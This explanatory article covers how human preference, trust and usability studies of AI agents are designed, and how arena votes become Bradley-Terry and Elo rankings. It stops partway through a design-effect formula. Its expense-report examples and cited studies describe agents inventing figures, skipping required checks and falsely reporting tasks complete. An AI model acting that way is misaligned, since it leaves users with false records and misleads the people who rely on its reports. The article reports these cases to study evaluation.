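# Human preference and trust studies of AI agents: design, biases and what they can establish

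## What a human judgement study of an agent measures

In a human judgement study, researchers evaluate an AI system by asking people which of two systems did better, how far they trust a system, or whether they can get their work done with it. They often record how people behave as well. Psychologists and human-factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, ran such studies on autopilots and factory controllers long before language models existed. Developers now run them on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or files. A judge is a person who evaluates an agent's work, and a model judge is an AI system in that role.

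### An expense report

Suppose an employee comes back from a work trip with a folder of six receipts for a flight, a hotel, three meals and a taxi. She asks an agent in one sentence to file her expense report. Company policy requires whoever files a report to check every card payment against the bank statement first.

That one sentence covers many actions. *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for long and repetitive computer work, describes how the agent has to open a receipt, read the amount, enter it in the form, and repeat this for every other receipt. Real claims take even more steps. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) traces an agent through a conference-travel claim that took 493 steps in five applications. The agent found account codes in a policy document, amounts in emailed receipts and the employee's staff number in an old report, and it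 compared the charges with a bank's website before submitting. One lodging receipt listed a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes above the total, so the agent could have copied any of several wrong numbers.

The full record of an agent's steps on one task is its trajectory. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write it as

τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, a_T, s_T)

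where s₀ is the screen at the start, each a is an action such as a click, and each later s is the screen that follows. The final result is what the agent leaves behind: here, the form and its attachments as they stand in the company's expense system. The agent's closing message is part of the trajectory and may misdescribe the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a booking, when the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. The same guide points out that anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates two things at once, the language model and the software around it that lets the model act.

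### Five questions that can have different answers

In another version of this task, the photograph of the taxi receipt is too dark and blurry to read, and the employee paid in cash, so the bank statement doesn't show the fare. The paper original shows $43. Agent A never opens the bank statement. It makes up a fare of $34, submits the report and ends with a friendly note saying that all six expenses are in. Agent B checks and enters the five card payments, leaves the taxi line empty, saves a draft and asks the employee for the fare.

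Neither agent has succeeded, because agent A claimed the wrong sum in its report and agent B has not finished. Agent B acted acceptably along the way, while agent A invented a number and skipped a check that the policy requires. An employee who sees A's filed report next to B's draft with a question attached may well prefer A. She might also rate A highly for trust and give it next month's folder. Agent A is also easy to use, since she typed one sentence and had nothing more to do. It could therefore score very well on preference, trust and usability even though the employee is nine dollars short and the company has a false record on file.

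*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that could not extract the data from images of bills, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the difficulty. The episode illustrates a kind of failure, but because the agent dates from 2025, it is little evidence of how common that failure is now.

Success and conduct are the easiest of the five to confuse, but either can be good when the other is bad. If agent A had happened to guess $43, its report would have been correct, but guessing would have been no more acceptable. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a similar case from airline customer service. An agent cancelled the two duplicate bookings a customer wanted removed, the database ended in the right state, and a benchmark that checks only outcomes gave full marks. However,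 the agent had skipped the lookup that would have confirmed the cancellations. In real use such a command can fail silently, so an agent that habitually skips the lookup will eventually report a cancellation that never happened.

The opposite case is an agent that does everything right but can't finish the task, for example because it finds the right product and is then blocked by a login page. Rosset and colleagues score every trajectory separately for process and outcome. The process score is the points the agent earned on a checklist divided by the points available, counting only the items that applied. The outcome score is a yes or no to whether "a reasonable user" would "consider the task done". The blocked agent can earn full process credit and still get a no for outcome.

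A judge asked only "How did the agent do?" could be answering any of the five questions, and two judges could give the same rating for different reasons. Researchers have to choose which question to study before they write the questionnaire.

### Three families of study

Preference studies measure which agent people would rather have had. They usually use pairwise comparisons, in which a person judges which of two agents did better on the same task, with or without the option of a tie. In *DSArena* (2026), for example, users submit their own data-analysis request, receive two complete analyses and vote without knowing which model produced which. These votes are relative, so an analysis can win even when both are wrong.

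Trust studies measure how far people are prepared to rely on an agent, while usability studies measure whether people can work with it at all. In a usability study, the question is whether the employee can state what she wants, follow what the agent is doing, stop or correct it, and get a report filed with reasonable effort.

Researchers in every family can record what people say or what they do. The employee may say she prefers agent B but open agent A the following week, or call an agent easy to use after struggling with it for twenty minutes. The distinction matters most for trust. Stated trust is how far people say they trust an agent, usually on a questionnaire. Revealed trust is the trust that researchers infer from behaviour, such as accepting advice, delegating a task or skipping a check. Most of the literature calls that behaviour reliance.

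### Trust and reliance

The standard definitions of trust and reliance come from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on automation, mostly in vehicles, plants and control rooms. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (a machine or another person) will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They treat reliance as a behaviour. They place both in a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

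The employee may believe that agent A reads receipts well, come to trust it, and intend to let it submit reports unchecked. If the finance department then makes her sign off every line, she checks them all, even though her trust has not changed. Lee and See list several factors that can keep trust from leading to reliance: lack of time, effort that outweighs the benefit, workload, and a person's confidence in doing the job alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may also have to rely on a system they do not trust much. For example, an employee who has little trust in the agent will probably still let it submit if the filing deadline is ten minutes away.

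Each measure therefore misleads when someone reads it as the other. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (XAI is research on making AI systems explain themselves), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) show how easily this happens by comparing two experiments that both reported on "trust". One defined it as the percentage of cases in which people followed a machine's prediction, while the other used a survey scale. A reader who compared their findings would be comparing a behaviour with an attitude. Records of conversations have the same limit. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) sort users' replies to chatbots into accepting, checking and challenging, and stress that these labels describe visible acts, not private trust.

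Lee and See's definition of trust includes vulnerability, so *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) argues that when laboratory participants have nothing to lose, their ratings on a trust scale measure confidence rather than trust. For example, a volunteer who rates agent A on a stranger's invented receipts risks nothing, unlike an employee whose name is on the claim.

People can trust and rely on an agent too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its crew let a faulty navigation system take it off course for 24 hours. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. The crew's error is now called over-reliance (following a system when it is wrong), and the operators' is called under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right). Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the agent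 is on the task at hand. If an agent reads digital invoices almost perfectly but photographs badly, an employee with calibrated trust accepts the hotel line, which came from an invoice, and checks the taxi line, which came from a photograph. An average trust score for the whole agent wouldn't show whether she does this.

### Ground truth, reliability and validity

Nobody can say that the employee's trust was misplaced without knowing what the taxi cost. Ground truth is an answer or outcome that researchers establish independently of the judgement they are testing. For the expense report, it consists of the receipts, the bank statement and the entry in the expense system, which show whether agent A succeeded. The log of actions shows whether the agent opened the bank statement. Such records can show that the agent the employee prefers made up a fare, or whether an agent deserved her trust,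 but they cannot show that she is mistaken about which agent she would rather use or how much she trusts it.

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. *SPHERE* (2025), a reporting checklist for evaluations of human-AI systems, divides it into stability over time, equivalence between versions of the same test, and internal consistency, which means that the items of one questionnaire measure one thing. Studies with several judges also need inter-rater agreement: how far different judges give the same verdict on the same item, after a correction for chance. The correction is larger than one might expect. Suppose two judges each approve 90 of 100 expense reports without reading any of them. By luck alone both will approve about 81 and both will reject about 1, so they agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common index of agreement, is

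κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which the judges agree and p_e is the share that chance would produce. With p_e at 0.82, agreement on 82 reports gives a kappa of 0, and agreement on 91 gives only 0.5.

Judges can also agree and be wrong. Two people who look only at the finished form will both pass agent A's report every time. Their judgements lack construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. Suppose a questionnaire asks how accurate the report is, but the judges never see the receipts. Their "accuracy" score leaves out the comparison with the receipts that would establish accuracy, and it probably reflects neat layout instead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls the first fault construct underrepresentation and the second construct-irrelevant variance. *Measurement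 Without Validity* (2026) lists the classic checks: whether a score covers everything it claims to cover, correlates with an outside criterion, correlates with related measures, and is independent of unrelated ones. An accuracy rating, for example, should rise with the number of correct lines and stay the same when someone changes the font.

A study has internal validity if the difference it finds between two conditions was caused by what the researchers varied. If employees choose for themselves which agent to try, and the ones at ease with software choose agent A, then A will look more usable regardless of its merits. Assigning people at random removes this problem but not others. The *Principles and Guidelines* also warn that providers may update a model in the middle of a study, so that people who used "agent A" in March used a different system from those who used it in April.

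External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks and settings. Online volunteers who file invented receipts for half an hour may tell researchers little about accountants who file hundreds a month and are responsible for the errors. Strength in one kind of validity does not make up for weakness in another. A randomised experiment that used the layout-driven "accuracy" score would give what the *Principles and Guidelines* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question".

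### Why agents are harder to judge than single answers

All of this applies to chatbots too, but a person judging a chatbot's answer can see all of it on one screen. A trajectory of several hundred steps does not fit on a screen, and Rosset and colleagues note that a failure may show only briefly, in one screenshot deep inside a long run. Distant steps also depend on each other. In the travel claim that XLANG Lab traced, the agent read the account codes at step 9 and began to fill in the new report at step 290. A judge who opens the record at step 290 sees an entry but cannot tell whether it is correct. Researchers can spare judges this work by showing them only the final result, but then the judges cannot assess the agent's conduct.

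Some actions don't show in the result. The form would look the same whether or not the agent had opened the bank statement, searched the employee's private mail for the taxi fare, or deleted the folder of receipts after uploading them. Rosset and colleagues check each trajectory separately for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping basket, because a checklist written in advance cannot cover every way a task might go wrong.

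Many tasks also have no single right answer. The hotel breakfast could go under lodging or under meals. Rosset and colleagues give the example of an agent that books the right table through a different reservation site from the one the user named. They assume that most users would be flexible about this, but some would not. A task can also allow more than one method, so *OSWorld 2.0* scores the state in which an agent leaves the computer, whatever the order of its steps. Even a carefully written standard can miss a good solution. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Low agreement between judges of an agent's work may therefore mean that some were careless, as it would for sums, or that they hold different but defensible ideas of a finished job.

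Finally, an agent given the same folder twice may act differently the second time. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). An employee who rates the agent after watching it file one perfect report is judging it on a single attempt.

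## Comparing two agents on the same task

One attempt at one task is weak evidence about an agent, so researchers who run pairwise comparisons collect many votes. Hundreds of people set tasks, watch two agents attempt them, and choose the better attempt. A statistical model, usually the Bradley-Terry model, then turns the votes into one strength score per agent. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a large study of this kind on agents that operate a whole desktop computer.

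### From a task to a vote

Users of Wang and colleagues' platform supply the tasks. They pick Windows or Ubuntu, upload files or open websites if they like, and type an instruction, which averages about 17 words. Instructions this short usually leave something out, such as where a file is, and the person who wrote one is the best judge of what it meant. However, the researchers don't choose which tasks are tried, and they have no reference answers to check the results against.

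The software then draws two agents at random and starts each on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre. Both machines have the same programs, versions and starting files. The agents run at the same time because a web page could change between separate runs, which would give them different tasks. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes the design of a similar platform that also gives both agents the same limits on steps and time. These measures don't control how outside websites respond, so a site may still show one agent a security check and let the other straight in.

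The software around the models is harder to equalise. Wang and colleagues used the developer's own agent software where it existed and a standard wrapper for the other models. A general-purpose model may therefore have ranked low because it was poor at using computers or because the wrapper didn't suit it.

Users vote before learning which agents they watched, so that a brand's reputation doesn't sway them. But people can sometimes recognize an agent without seeing its name. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, removed model names from the files their judges compared, but concede that the judges could have guessed the models from their style. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

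Researchers should also randomise which agent appears on which side. If agent A were always on the left, a habit of picking the left-hand attempt would count as a preference for A. With a model judge, researchers can also run every comparison twice with the sides swapped, as Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) do in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, but a human judge would remember the first round.

Studies differ most in what the judge sees, which can be a replay of the trajectory, the final result alone, or a working product to try out. Wang and colleagues show two replays side by side, with screen images from before and after each action and marks for clicks and typing. For the expense report in the previous section, a replay would reveal that agent A skipped the bank statement, but only to a judge who notices the missing step.

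Users of the platform then vote for either agent, a tie, or a tie in which both were bad. About a third of all votes were ties, and the ranking treats both kinds as half a win for each agent, so two excellent attempts have the same effect on the scores as two useless ones. Kovuru and Jannu make "both unacceptable" a separate verdict and also let judges abstain, so people don't have to guess about a task they don't understand.

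Last, the researchers discard some votes. Wang and colleagues removed duplicate tasks, small talk, broken recordings, and tasks that needed an online account, a payment or a restart of the machine. They also dropped any agent that users had marked correct in fewer than 10 of 100 votes. These rules are sensible, but they change which tasks and agents the result covers. The expense report, for example, would have been removed because it requires a login to the company's system.

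### The votes in Computer Agent Arena

Wang and colleagues collected 3,418 votes, 1,773 from unpaid visitors and 1,645 from people they hired through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. After filtering, they kept 2,201 votes on 12 agents. They report 1,058 users, but this seems to be the count before filtering, because it includes 821 paid participants, and according to the paper's appendix the 682 valid paid votes came from only 481 people.

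If the appendix is right, the other 1,500 or so votes came from at most 237 visitors, an average of more than six each. The filter also removed well over half of the paid votes but only about one in seven of the visitors' votes. The ranking therefore depends more on a fairly small group of volunteers than a reader would expect from the total. People who seek out a site for testing computer agents are probably more technical than most, and more forgiving of agents that only partly work.

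To check whether other people would have voted the same way, the researchers gave 100 recordings to three new judges each. They report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is how often pairs of judges disagreed and D_e is how often they would have disagreed if someone had shuffled all the verdicts at random among the recordings. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The idea is the same as in Cohen's kappa, but alpha works with any number of judges, tolerates missing verdicts, and can count a near miss (one judge says "correct", another "partially correct") as a smaller disagreement than a flat contradiction.

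Alpha was 0.72 for preference, 0.78 for correctness, 0.70 for efficiency and 0.68 for safety. If the judges had used "A", "B" and "tie" equally often, randomly shuffled verdicts would disagree two times in three. An alpha of 0.72 would then mean that pairs of judges disagreed in about 19% of cases (0.28 × 0.67) and agreed in about 81%. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised researchers to rely on data above 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. All four values are in the tentative range.

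That level of agreement is respectable for work this open-ended. But all three judges watched the same recording, so their agreement shows that people interpret the recording in the same way. None of the judges could have seen anything the recording left out.

Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first with a score of 1167, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1140), UI-TARS-1.5 (1092) and OpenAI's Operator (1064). GPT-5 ranked eighth and Gemini 2.5 Pro last. These agents date from 2024 and 2025, so the ranking is of little use for choosing an agent now, but how it compares with the OSWorld ranking still matters. OSWorld is a benchmark in which scripts check the state of the computer after a fixed set of tasks.

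Wang and colleagues describe "striking ranking reversals", which seems a little strong for OSWorld. They chart the ranks of five agents, and if we use the arena's order from the table of scores, the only change is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5 swap second and third place. (The chart has UI-TARS-1.5 and Operator the other way round from the table.) The arena differs much more from WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, where the order was Operator, UI-TARS-1.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and voters exactly reversed it. The strongest evidence of a gap with OSWorld comes from CoAct-1, an agent outside those five that can write code as well as click. Its developers reported a leading 60.1% success rate on a revised OSWorld, but users marked it correct in 41.8% of its attempts and it finished fifth, although on only 110 votes.

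Such a gap may arise because people notice things that scripts miss, or because they bring different tasks. The researchers sorted 1,000 user tasks with the help of a language model and found that only 20.7% resembled OSWorld's. When they recomputed the scores for each group, the order changed, and UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the OSWorld-like tasks. Both groups had the same kind of judge and the same voting form, so at least part of the difference comes from the tasks. This makes the reversals weaker evidence that people notice things scripts miss.

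### What wins votes

Wang and colleagues also examined what the winning attempts had in common and found that correctness ranked first. Agents that users marked correct more often also won more often, and the relationship was strong and roughly linear.

This is plausible, but the same person gave both answers on the same form, and someone who has just chosen agent A is likely to judge its correctness generously. On the expense report, an employee who looked only at the tidy form could vote for agent A and also mark it correct. That response would count as evidence that correctness wins votes, even though the agent invented the taxi fare. To separate correctness from preference, researchers need a correctness label from someone who checked the receipts and never saw the vote. The alpha of 0.78 doesn't rule out this bias, since the extra judges also gave both labels from the same recordings.

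The finding may also depend on how often these agents failed. Users marked the best agent correct about half the time and the worst about one time in ten, so in many pairs only one attempt worked. When both agents nearly always succeed, few votes can depend on correctness, and more will probably depend on layout or manner.

Speed and step count made little difference to users' preferences. In sessions where users marked both agents correct, the winner took an average of only 1.15 fewer steps and was only 1.93 seconds faster than the loser. However, users see the two replays after both agents have stopped, so they wait for the slower one whichever they prefer. An employee who works with one agent every day would save time if it were faster, and may well care about that.

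Users also gave credit for partial progress and for recovery from mistakes. In one session, a user wanted an agent to lock a PDF with a password and then reopen it to prove that the lock had worked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did all of this. UI-TARS-1.5 found the right window but then kept clicking and typing at a password box that did not respond, until its run ended. The user preferred Claude but still marked the other attempt partially correct. In another session, where the task was to replace a word throughout a document and colour it red, the user marked both attempts partially correct but still preferred one.

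The main evidence for this finding is 100 cases that the researchers selected and read. Selected cases show that people sometimes vote this way, but not how often. The researchers also counted the steps at which an agent's written reasoning contained words like "retry" or "mistake". Agents with more of these steps won more votes, but they were also correct more often. Users may have liked the reflection itself or the better work that came out of it.

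The result most useful to a designer is that win rates on the platform were highest when the agent stopped to ask the user one or two questions, and lower when it asked none or many. This doesn't establish that asking once or twice improves an agent's work. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers single out for asking well, was also the strongest agent overall, so its questions and its wins may both come from its ability. An agent that asks five times is often stuck. A fair test would give the same agent the same tasks with the question function switched on and off at random.

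CoAct-1 poses a different problem because it often ran code where other agents clicked through menus. Wang and colleagues found that it frequently chose the wrong tool and made errors that were "invisible in the GUI replay". They think it received fewer votes because of this opacity. Such a recording shows less of an agent's work the more the agent relies on code, so the replay could equally have hidden good work. A script that compared six receipts with a bank statement in one second would look, in a series of screenshots, like an agent doing nothing. Judges could have marked down a sound method or passed a faulty one, and the votes alone don't show which happened more often.

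### Other judges, other views of the work

Changing how much of a recording judges see can be enough to change the ranking of agents. Wang and colleagues cut 100 pairs of recordings to their first 15 steps and had three people judge them again. The new ranking correlated with the original at 0.71, where 1 means the same order. Some of that drop is probably noise from the small sample, but an agent that prepares slowly and finishes well must be at some disadvantage when judges see only the early steps.

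Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *BrowserArena*, tested whether new people would agree with the original user's vote. Their agents browse the live web, and all five models ran in the same browser software, which removes the problem of unequal wrappers. The researchers kept 109 votes from 98 people. They counted votes for "left", "right" and "tie" but excluded votes that both agents were bad, because they wanted to measure partial progress even when both had failed. They then collected 165 judgements on 25 of the tasks from new people, who saw the same records.

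The new judges' majority vote matched the original vote on 63.2% of the tasks, and individual judges agreed with each other 57.6% of the time. With ties removed, these figures rose to 100% and 83%, respectively. Anupam and colleagues conclude that people largely agree on which agent is better but differ in how large a gap they need to see before they pick a winner instead of calling a tie.

That may be right, but removing the ties also removes the close cases, where people are most likely to disagree, and there were only 25 tasks to begin with. The percentages are also not corrected for chance. The newcomers spent an average of 57 seconds on each choice, which is not long for comparing two runs of many steps. The original users spent about 35 minutes on a session in which they wrote the task, went through both records step by step and then voted.

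One result is a reason to be cautious about the votes. The winning agent ran on DeepSeek R1, the only one of the five models that cannot see images. In a separate test of 80 tasks on the BBC's website, a model judge reviewed the trajectories and found that R1 never detected the privacy banner covering part of the page. Yet R1 marked its tasks as complete more often than any other model. Its first place could be luck, since the 109 votes were spread over five models. People who can't easily check an agent's work may also favor one that readily reports success.

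When the agent's job is to build something, judges can try out the product. Chi and colleagues collected 6,858 comparisons from Code Arena, a public site where a user describes a website, two anonymous models each build it, and the user votes. They publicly released 6,390 of the comparisons. They kept only votes from users who had spent between 60 seconds and 10 minutes interacting with the two sites. The minimum excludes people who voted after a glance at the landing page, but the remaining users may still have missed the parts that were broken. The maximum may exclude some of the most thorough testers along with people who left the page open.

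Trying a product seems to give judges information that its code does not. Chi and colleagues had model judges predict the human votes. Gemini 3 Flash was right 65.6% of the time from the code alone and 69.1% when it also had a record of another agent clicking through the two sites. A second model judge showed no clear gain. The dataset is skewed because the researchers removed all ties, all sites that failed to build, and all pairs with nearly identical code. It is useful for studying what people like in working websites but poorly suited to measuring how often the agents fail.

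In all of these studies, the judges are ordinary users. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI instead recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience. These professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as spreadsheets, legal documents and slide decks, and supplied a finished human version of each. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared unlabeled files from the model and the human. Each comparison took over an hour, and the researchers put the cost of an expert's first review at $86. A comparison on Wang and colleagues' platform costs about $1.24, including computing.

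The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If they had used only two verdicts, equally often, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be 0.42. Even experts who spend an hour on a comparison therefore often disagree about whose work is better. They also saw only the final files. In this design, a professional accountant would be more likely than the employee to ask where the $34 taxi fare came from, but would have no record of how the agent arrived at it.

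In October 2025, the best model in that study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against the human in 47.6% of comparisons. That figure is now far out of date. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 led GDPval-AA, a variant of the benchmark, according to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*. Some newer work on the GDPval tasks replaces the experts with model judges, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original study's. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) includes a check of one such judge, which agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). This looks the same as the experts' rate of agreement with each other, but with so few comparisons the judge's true rate could be from about 55% to 84%.

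*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) also compared agents with paid professionals, on 240 freelance projects such as animations, floor plans and web games. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned job, given that the professional's version satisfied the brief. This is a stricter test than asking which version was better. Three evaluators judged each project, in 11.4 minutes on average, and the majority decided. The automation rate is the share of projects that passed.

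Agreement on this verdict was 94.4%, but this appears to be a raw percentage, and the best agent at the time passed only 2.5% of the projects. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree on about 95% of them. The figure therefore shows that evaluators could agree when work was bad, but gives very little evidence about whether they could agree on good work. However, Mazeika and colleagues audited every piece of work that the evaluators had passed.

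Scores have since risen substantially. The best agent reached 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* confirms that people still judged every deliverable. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model at high effort and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Two evaluators who each passed 41.3% of deliverables at random would agree only 52% of the time, so a new agreement figure would now be informative. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex, and suggested countering this with more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations.

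### Choosing and rating

When each person sees both agents' work and picks the better one, differences in how strictly people grade cancel out. These differences can distort the result if people instead rate each agent separately, say from 1 to 10. Suppose a strict accountant would give agent A's report a 4 and agent B's a 5, while a lenient one would give them 8 and 9. Both think B is better, but if the lenient accountant rates only A and the strict one rates only B, A wins by 8 to 5. Direct comparison also has no maximum score. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that if models outgrow the human baseline, researchers can replace it with a stronger model and keep making comparisons.

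Tying the points on a rating scale to things a judge can observe can make ratings more consistent. In *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026), three model judges scored 92 attempts to turn a visual design into a working website. Average agreement between judges (kappa) was 0.46 with criteria written by a language model and 0.60 with criteria written by experienced engineers, such as whether the agent had inspected the design before it started coding. Pairwise choices by human experts, used as an independent check on the ranking, showed the same main division between the agents. But an expert has to spend time writing such criteria for each kind of task, whereas anyone can say which of two attempts they prefer.

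Direct comparisons can also separate agents that score almost the same on an absolute standard. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, the automation rates of six agents ran from 0.8% to 2.5%, a difference of about four projects. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare the agents' work directly and choose the version closer to something a client would accept. The resulting scores ran from 411 to 509, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000, and ChatGPT agent moved from fifth place to third. Judges found these comparisons harder, though. Each comparison took 17.4 minutes, and judges agreed 56.9% of the time on a three-way verdict, where chance would give about 33%. Outright contradictions, with one vote for each agent, occurred in only 5.9% of cases.

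A choice between two attempts doesn't show how good either one is. If the evaluators had only compared agents with each other, readers would have learned that the agent called Manus was the best of the six, but not that clients would have rejected about 97% of its work. Similarly, a vote for agent A over agent B on the expense report counts as much as a vote between two flawless reports. A single vote also doesn't record how much better the preferred attempt was.

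A loss is just as ambiguous. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human professional and asked other experts how bad its work was. The most common answer was that it was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", and in 23% the new expert thought the model's version was better. The win rate counts all of these as the same loss, although an employer could use the acceptable work and might be sued over the catastrophic work.

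The obvious fix is to ask both which agent did better and whether each did well enough. Wang and colleagues do this with their correctness labels, and Kovuru and Jannu do part of it by including the verdict that both are unacceptable. The employee could then prefer agent A's finished report to agent B's draft and still record that neither was ready to submit, provided she had seen the taxi receipt.

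## Turning votes into rankings

To rank a dozen agents, researchers have to combine thousands of votes. If they ranked the agents by the share of votes each one won, an agent that had mostly met weak opponents would look better than it is. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for the strength of the opponents. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and Kovuru and Jannu trace the idea back to Zermelo's work on chess tournaments.

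### From win rates to scores

The model gives each agent a positive number π, its strength, and assumes that the odds of A beating B equal the ratio of their strengths. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 2, the odds are 3 to 2 and A should win 60% of the votes. In general,

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the strength, θ = ln π. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by π_A then gives

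P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The probability now depends only on the difference between the two values. Adding 5 to every agent's θ does not change any prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary and a score is meaningful only relative to the other agents' scores.

Published rankings usually convert θ to the scale of the Elo system, which chess players use for their ratings:

R = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × θ ≈ 1000 + 173.7 × θ

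On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 100 points means the stronger agent should win about 64% of the votes, and 200 points means about 76%.

With only two agents, the best estimate of the odds is wins divided by losses. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, the odds are 60/40 = 1.5, and A's lead is 400 × log₁₀(1.5) ≈ 70 points.

With more agents, software searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Under those scores, each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The model can also estimate results for pairs that never met. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, B wins 60 of 100 against C, and A never meets C. The model multiplies the odds, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time. A study therefore needs far fewer votes, since 12 agents form 66 pairs.

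The Elo system updates scores after each vote. The winner gains K × (1 − p) points, where p is its chance of winning based on the old scores, and the loser drops by a similar amount. In Kovuru and Jannu's design, K starts at 48 for a new agent, so beating an equally rated opponent earns it 24 points. Elo scores depend on the order in which votes arrive. That suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but a fixed version of an agent stays the same, so its early votes should count as much as its late ones.

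Chatbot Arena is a public website where people type a request and choose between answers from two unnamed models. It started with Elo in 2023 and later moved to the Bradley-Terry model (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*). Most of the evidence on how such rankings fail comes from this site, now called Arena. It mostly compares single answers, but agent arenas use the same statistical methods.

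### How many votes a lead needs

A lead of 70 Elo points, which corresponds to a 60% win rate, is uncertain when it is based on 100 votes. The standard error of the win rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, so the 95% interval runs from 50.4% to 69.6%, or a lead of about 3 to 144 points. This interval only just excludes a tie. An exact calculation, which doesn't rely on the bell-curve approximation, puts the lower end at 49.7%, so its interval includes a tie.

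Suppose A's true win rate against B is 55%, a lead of about 35 points. Researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm when the agents are equal, need

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

independent votes between these two agents. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number, so a true win rate of 52.5% takes about 3,100 votes.

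These numbers are large for agent studies. In Computer Agent Arena, the desktop-agent study from the previous section, Claude Sonnet 4 led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 27 points. If the scores follow the usual scale, that lead implies an expected win rate of about 54%, and detecting it would take roughly 1,300 direct votes between the two. The study collected 2,201 votes across all 66 pairs of agents, or about 33 per pair. Indirect comparisons through other agents help, but even if the votes were independent and evenly spread, the margin of error on the gap would be plus or minus 40 to 50 points. The data therefore don't establish which agent was better.

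Votes between unevenly matched agents are also less informative. Kovuru and Jannu measure the information in one vote as p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one of the agents wins. This is 0.25 for an even match but 0.09 when one agent wins 90% of the time. Their system therefore gives priority to pairs of agents with similar scores.

For a whole ranking, researchers often calculate the intervals by bootstrapping. From a set of 2,201 votes, they draw 2,201 at random with replacement, so some votes appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute every score from that sample, repeat the process perhaps a thousand times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of each agent's scores. Arena used this method until July 2025, when it switched to a formula that gave nearly identical intervals with much less computation, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

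A score's interval still doesn't directly show how uncertain the model's rank is. Arena now publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst rank each model could hold based on all the models' intervals. In the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, Arena's ranking software from when the site was called LMArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an interval of about 1118 to 1131, above every other model's, so it could only rank first. An earlier preview of the same model came second, with an interval of 1082 to 1114. Four models below it had intervals that reached above 1082, so it could have ranked anywhere from second to sixth.

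This rule is cautious, because two agents can have overlapping intervals and still differ reliably. In an invented example with 211 votes, Kovuru and Jannu get overlapping intervals of 1073 to 1206 for the top agent and 988 to 1111 for the second. Yet when they randomly redraw every score within its uncertainty, the top agent stays first 97% of the time.

### One person, many votes

All of these calculations assume that votes are independent. But a person who likes terse agents will favour them in every comparison, so a tenth vote from the same person adds less than a first vote from someone new. If everyone casts m votes, and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same person, the variance grows by the design effect:

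design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

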